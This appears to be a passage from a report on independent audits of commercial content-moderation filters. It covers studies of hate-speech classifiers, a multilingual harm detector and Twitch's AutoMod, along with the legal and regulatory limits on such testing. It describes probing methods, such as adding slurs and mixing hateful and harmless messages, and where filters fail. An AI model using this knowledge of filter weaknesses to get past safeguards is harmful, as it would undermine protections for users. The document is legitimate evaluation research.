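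| Misses: implicit hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |

Counter-speech is a reply that challenges hate, often by quoting it. The 9% for Amazon is the share of its false alarms in the sample that were counter-speech. The study did not measure how much counter-speech Amazon blocks. The paper concludes that all the services over-moderate reclaimed slurs, but the readers attributed none of Google's or Perspective's false alarms to these slurs. The readers used a separate code for other mistakes involving slurs, so where they drew the line between the two codes may partly explain this. The evidence of over-moderation is much stronger for neutral sentences that merely name a group, because the word swaps also support it.

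The reading also showed how uncertain the labels were. The researchers thought 10% of OpenAI's "false alarms" were hateful and were unsure about another 13%. They thought 12% of its "misses" were harmless and were unsure about another 18%. When the two readers separately labeled the same sample, they agreed moderately well, with a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the error rates in the first table are therefore too high, though doubtful labels can't explain a gap as large as the one between Google and Perspective.

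### Test texts that leak into training

A classifier can score well on a public test because its developer trained it on the same texts. Amazon's classifier was right 92% of the time on the comments collected by Jigsaw, far more often than on any other dataset, and *Watching the Watchers* suggests that Amazon may have trained it on them. Perspective's AUC was 97.2% on Civil Comments, which its developer published, but between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets. Another possible explanation for part of these differences is that the comments are longer than the texts in the other datasets, which gives a classifier more information. Most services did relatively well on them.

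Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping some texts private, but only until they run the test, because the provider receives every text and may be able to store it. Using new texts for each round is safer, but it makes it harder to tell whether a change in the results comes from the filter or from the new texts.

Hartmann and colleagues ran their main tests twice, in spring and summer 2024, and got consistent results. OpenAI released a new moderation model that September, so the study's figures for OpenAI are for a classifier the company has since replaced. An audit of this size is hard to repeat after every update. Hartmann said in a Weizenbaum Institute interview, *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), that the project had taken more than a year and that he was looking for ways to get useful results from fewer queries.

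### A test in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk

Most black-box tests cover hate speech in English. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested how well a commercial service detects other harms in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service, Tuteliq Detect, screens messages on platforms with young users. The test covered payment fraud, recruitment for money laundering, social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), romance scams, gambling harm and bullying.

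Language models wrote all 2,332 test cases, about half of them harmless. Many of the harmless ones, such as a bank's real warning about fraud, covered the same subjects as the harmful ones. Others kept most of the words of a harmful message but left out the request for money or passwords. In the first attempt, another model classified 38 of 71 such messages written by Google's Gemini as still harmful, and Tuzhykov had them rewritten.

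A message counted as harmful if it came from the person doing harm, or if a victim or bystander described ongoing harm. A victim's account of a scam that had ended counted as harmless. A message counted as flagged if the service recommended that somebody act on it.

| Language | Cases | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,410 | 88.6% | 1.3% |
| Ukrainian, original | 337 | 92.6% | 4.3% |
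| Ukrainian, translated from English | 238 | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Surzhyk | 95 | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Alternating Ukrainian and Russian | 84 | 95.2% | 0.0% |

The service did better in Ukrainian than one would expect from the vendor's documentation, which lists the language as being in beta. Among cases that existed in both languages, the service was right only in English 4 times and only in Ukrainian 7 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It flagged none of the harmless messages in Surzhyk, but that sample is so small that the false positive rate could still be as high as 7.6%.

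The service's biggest weakness, which was unrelated to language, was in detecting reports by bystanders. It caught only 63.6% of these, compared with 95.1% of messages from people doing harm and 89.9% of those from current victims. A school that relied on it could miss many messages from pupils who see a classmate being bullied. The test did not use the service's special settings for such reports, which might improve its recall.

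For gambling content, the service's risk scores separated every harmful English case from every harmless one, but the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful cases. The error came from the rule that turned scores into recommendations, not from the classifier. A tester who recorded only the recommendations would have blamed the classifier.

These recall figures are probably too high for messages written by people. The service caught 93.6% of the harmful cases written by Claude and 89.5% of those by Gemini. As a check, Tuzhykov included 54 cases written by a third model, Qwen, and the service caught only 19 of the 28 harmful ones (68%). A planned set written by people was never finished. One person reviewed the labels, with help from a language model, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

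### An update in the middle of the study

Results like those in the same study can go out of date quickly, because Tuteliq released new versions almost every day. Tuzhykov also ran the whole test three times on one version on 12 October 2026, and 3.2% of the cases got a different decision in at least one run.

The next day's run tested a new version of the service, with the same underlying model but different software around it. The run also included the source of most messages, such as a group chat or a helpline. The service caught 94.3% of the harmful cases, up from 90.5% in the last of the three earlier runs, and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones, up from 1.6%. The added information can't explain all of this, because the share of harmful cases caught also rose among the 443 cases sent exactly as before, from 90.0% to 97.3%. That was a much bigger change than between two runs of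 the same version.

Tuteliq labels each version, so the cause could be traced. If a provider changed its filter without announcing it, a researcher would see only that the results were different. Sending the same few hundred texts every week would at least show when something had changed.

### The link to the vendor

Tuzhykov discloses that ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for the study, and that Tuteliq had engaged ImproveIT for it. Tuteliq provided free access and its own testing software. It reviewed the paper for factual errors before publication, but had no editorial control and did not pay the researcher directly.

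The study is therefore closer to the paid audits described earlier than to *Lost in Moderation*, even though it uses a black-box test. It reports some findings that are unwelcome to the vendor, particularly the missed bystander reports, and this counts in its favour. Researchers can ask for the test cases and rerun them, but not on the October version once Tuteliq has withdrawn it. They also can't check the service's decision on each case, because Tuteliq treats the service's responses as confidential.

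### Testing through live accounts

Some filters have no separate interface for developers, so researchers have to test them inside the product. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, which screens chat messages on the video-streaming site Twitch. They chose Twitch after surveying 43 large platforms, partly because they could send hateful test messages in channels that nobody outside the team would see, and so avoid harming other users.

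The team used three automated accounts. One posted messages, another watched the chat to see which ones appeared, and a third received AutoMod's notices of which messages it had blocked and why. The messages came from four datasets, including ToxiGen and SBIC. The team sent about 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025. The paper's summary gives the number of comments as just over 107,000, so some were presumably sent more than once.

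At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. It caught only about 7% in each of the two datasets of implicit hate. In a third dataset, designed to fool classifiers, it blocked 41% of both the hateful and the harmless messages, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect offensive messages. The researchers took 110 offensive messages that it had let through, replaced the ordinary names of groups with slurs, and sent them again. It blocked all 110. They also had a language model write harmless educational or supportive sentences containing sensitive words. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such words when the speaker's supportive intent is clear. One of the blocked messages was "All LGBTQ people should live freely".

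The team also tested whether AutoMod considers the rest of a conversation. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent on their own, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed the hateful messages with 100 harmless ones.

Testing on a live product caused problems that a developer's interface would have avoided. Twitch repeatedly banned the team's accounts, probably because they looked fraudulent, and the team had to create 30 developer accounts. Some messages also disappeared without reaching the chat or triggering a notice from AutoMod. Most contained slurs, so Shukla and colleagues suspect that another, site-wide filter had removed them first. If the team had used only AutoMod's notices, it would have counted those messages as misses.

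### Telling the filter from the model

Chatbots make this problem worse because an apology may come from the filter or from the model. A test that counts apologies therefore measures the whole service. It can show whether users can get a racist joke, for instance, but not which part the provider should fix.

Researchers can distinguish a filter's blocks from the model's own refusals in a few ways. Some cloud services return an error code that identifies the filter. Others let customers switch the filter off, as the researchers did in the Oversight Board's test of political speech, so that any remaining refusals come from the model. Testers can also send text straight to a standalone service such as OpenAI's moderation classifier, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the hate speech filter for ChatGPT. Outsiders can't confirm that ChatGPT uses the same version and thresholds, so the classifier's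 error rates may not apply to ChatGPT's filter.

### Terms of service

Testing a filter requires sending harmful text, which most services forbid. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that their messages broke Twitch's terms of service. They relied on *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which a US federal trial court held that breaking a website's terms does not in itself violate the main US law against computer hacking.

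That ruling offers limited protection. It concerned criminal law, so a company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. It has no force outside the United States, and some of the Twitch researchers worked in India. A ban can also disrupt more than one test, for example if a university loses access to a cloud service that other departments use.

The team told Twitch about its findings before publishing them. Early disclosure gives a company time to fix problems and may make it less likely to treat the researchers as attackers, but it is not a legal defence.

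### Illegal images and the UK's authorised testers

The risk is far greater for child sexual abuse material. A tester has to request such an image to find out whether an image generator's filter blocks it, and may have committed a serious crime if the filter fails. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could make these images, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. The memorandum says the same about extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

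In November 2025 the UK government announced a scheme for "authorised testers", who would include technology firms and child safety charities, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the testing extends beyond images to other child abuse offences, such as giving advice on grooming techniques, so the scheme could also apply to text filters.

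The scheme became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the Act gives a minister the power to permit testing. The minister must first make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament have to approve, and then authorise each tester. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reported in July that only some parts of the Act had come into force. A tester has no defence under the scheme until the regulations are in force and the minister has authorised that tester.

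A minister told Parliament that authorised testers would face rigorous oversight and mandatory safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The regulations can also require testers to pay towards the cost of running the scheme and make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions of their authorisation. Strict rules are reasonable for such material, but the fees and security requirements could exclude a small university team. If only companies and their partners qualify, the public will still depend on them for test results.

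Researchers without authorisation can safely test for over-blocking with lawful text, for instance by checking whether a filter blocks a parent's question about how to talk to a child about abuse. They can't measure how much illegal material the filter misses.

### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA offers researchers in the EU data from inside the company, which a black-box test can't provide. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains. They must belong to an independent research institution and have no commercial ties, according to UKE's *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025). National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators vet the applications.

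The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data*, 2025). Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* describes a meeting between regulators and companies to support the first requests.

A vetted researcher could ask for random samples of blocked and allowed prompts and use them to estimate the filter's precision and recall on real traffic. HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access* states that the request has to be necessary and proportionate. Private conversations would also need strong protection, so a regulator might prefer to let the researcher analyse them on the company's own systems.

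Article 40 also requires the largest services to give researchers access to public data. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to consider this option before applying for vetting. This option is useful for studying posts on a social network but of little use for studying a chatbot, whose blocked prompts are never public.

ChatGPT's added duties under the DSA start in January 2027, so researchers may then be able to request data about its filter. If the designation covers only the search function, which is disputed, OpenAI could refuse to provide data about conversations that don't involve a web search. The company can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken security, and it might argue that disclosing exact thresholds would do so.

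Article 40 still doesn't cover many commercial filters. Google's search engine has duties under it, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw, which runs Perspective API, does not. Filters that businesses rent through a cloud service also fall outside it, because the designation applies to particular platforms and search engines, not to every product a company sells. Article 40 doesn't protect black-box testers either, since it gives researchers a right to request data, not permission to send thousands of hateful messages through a company's product.
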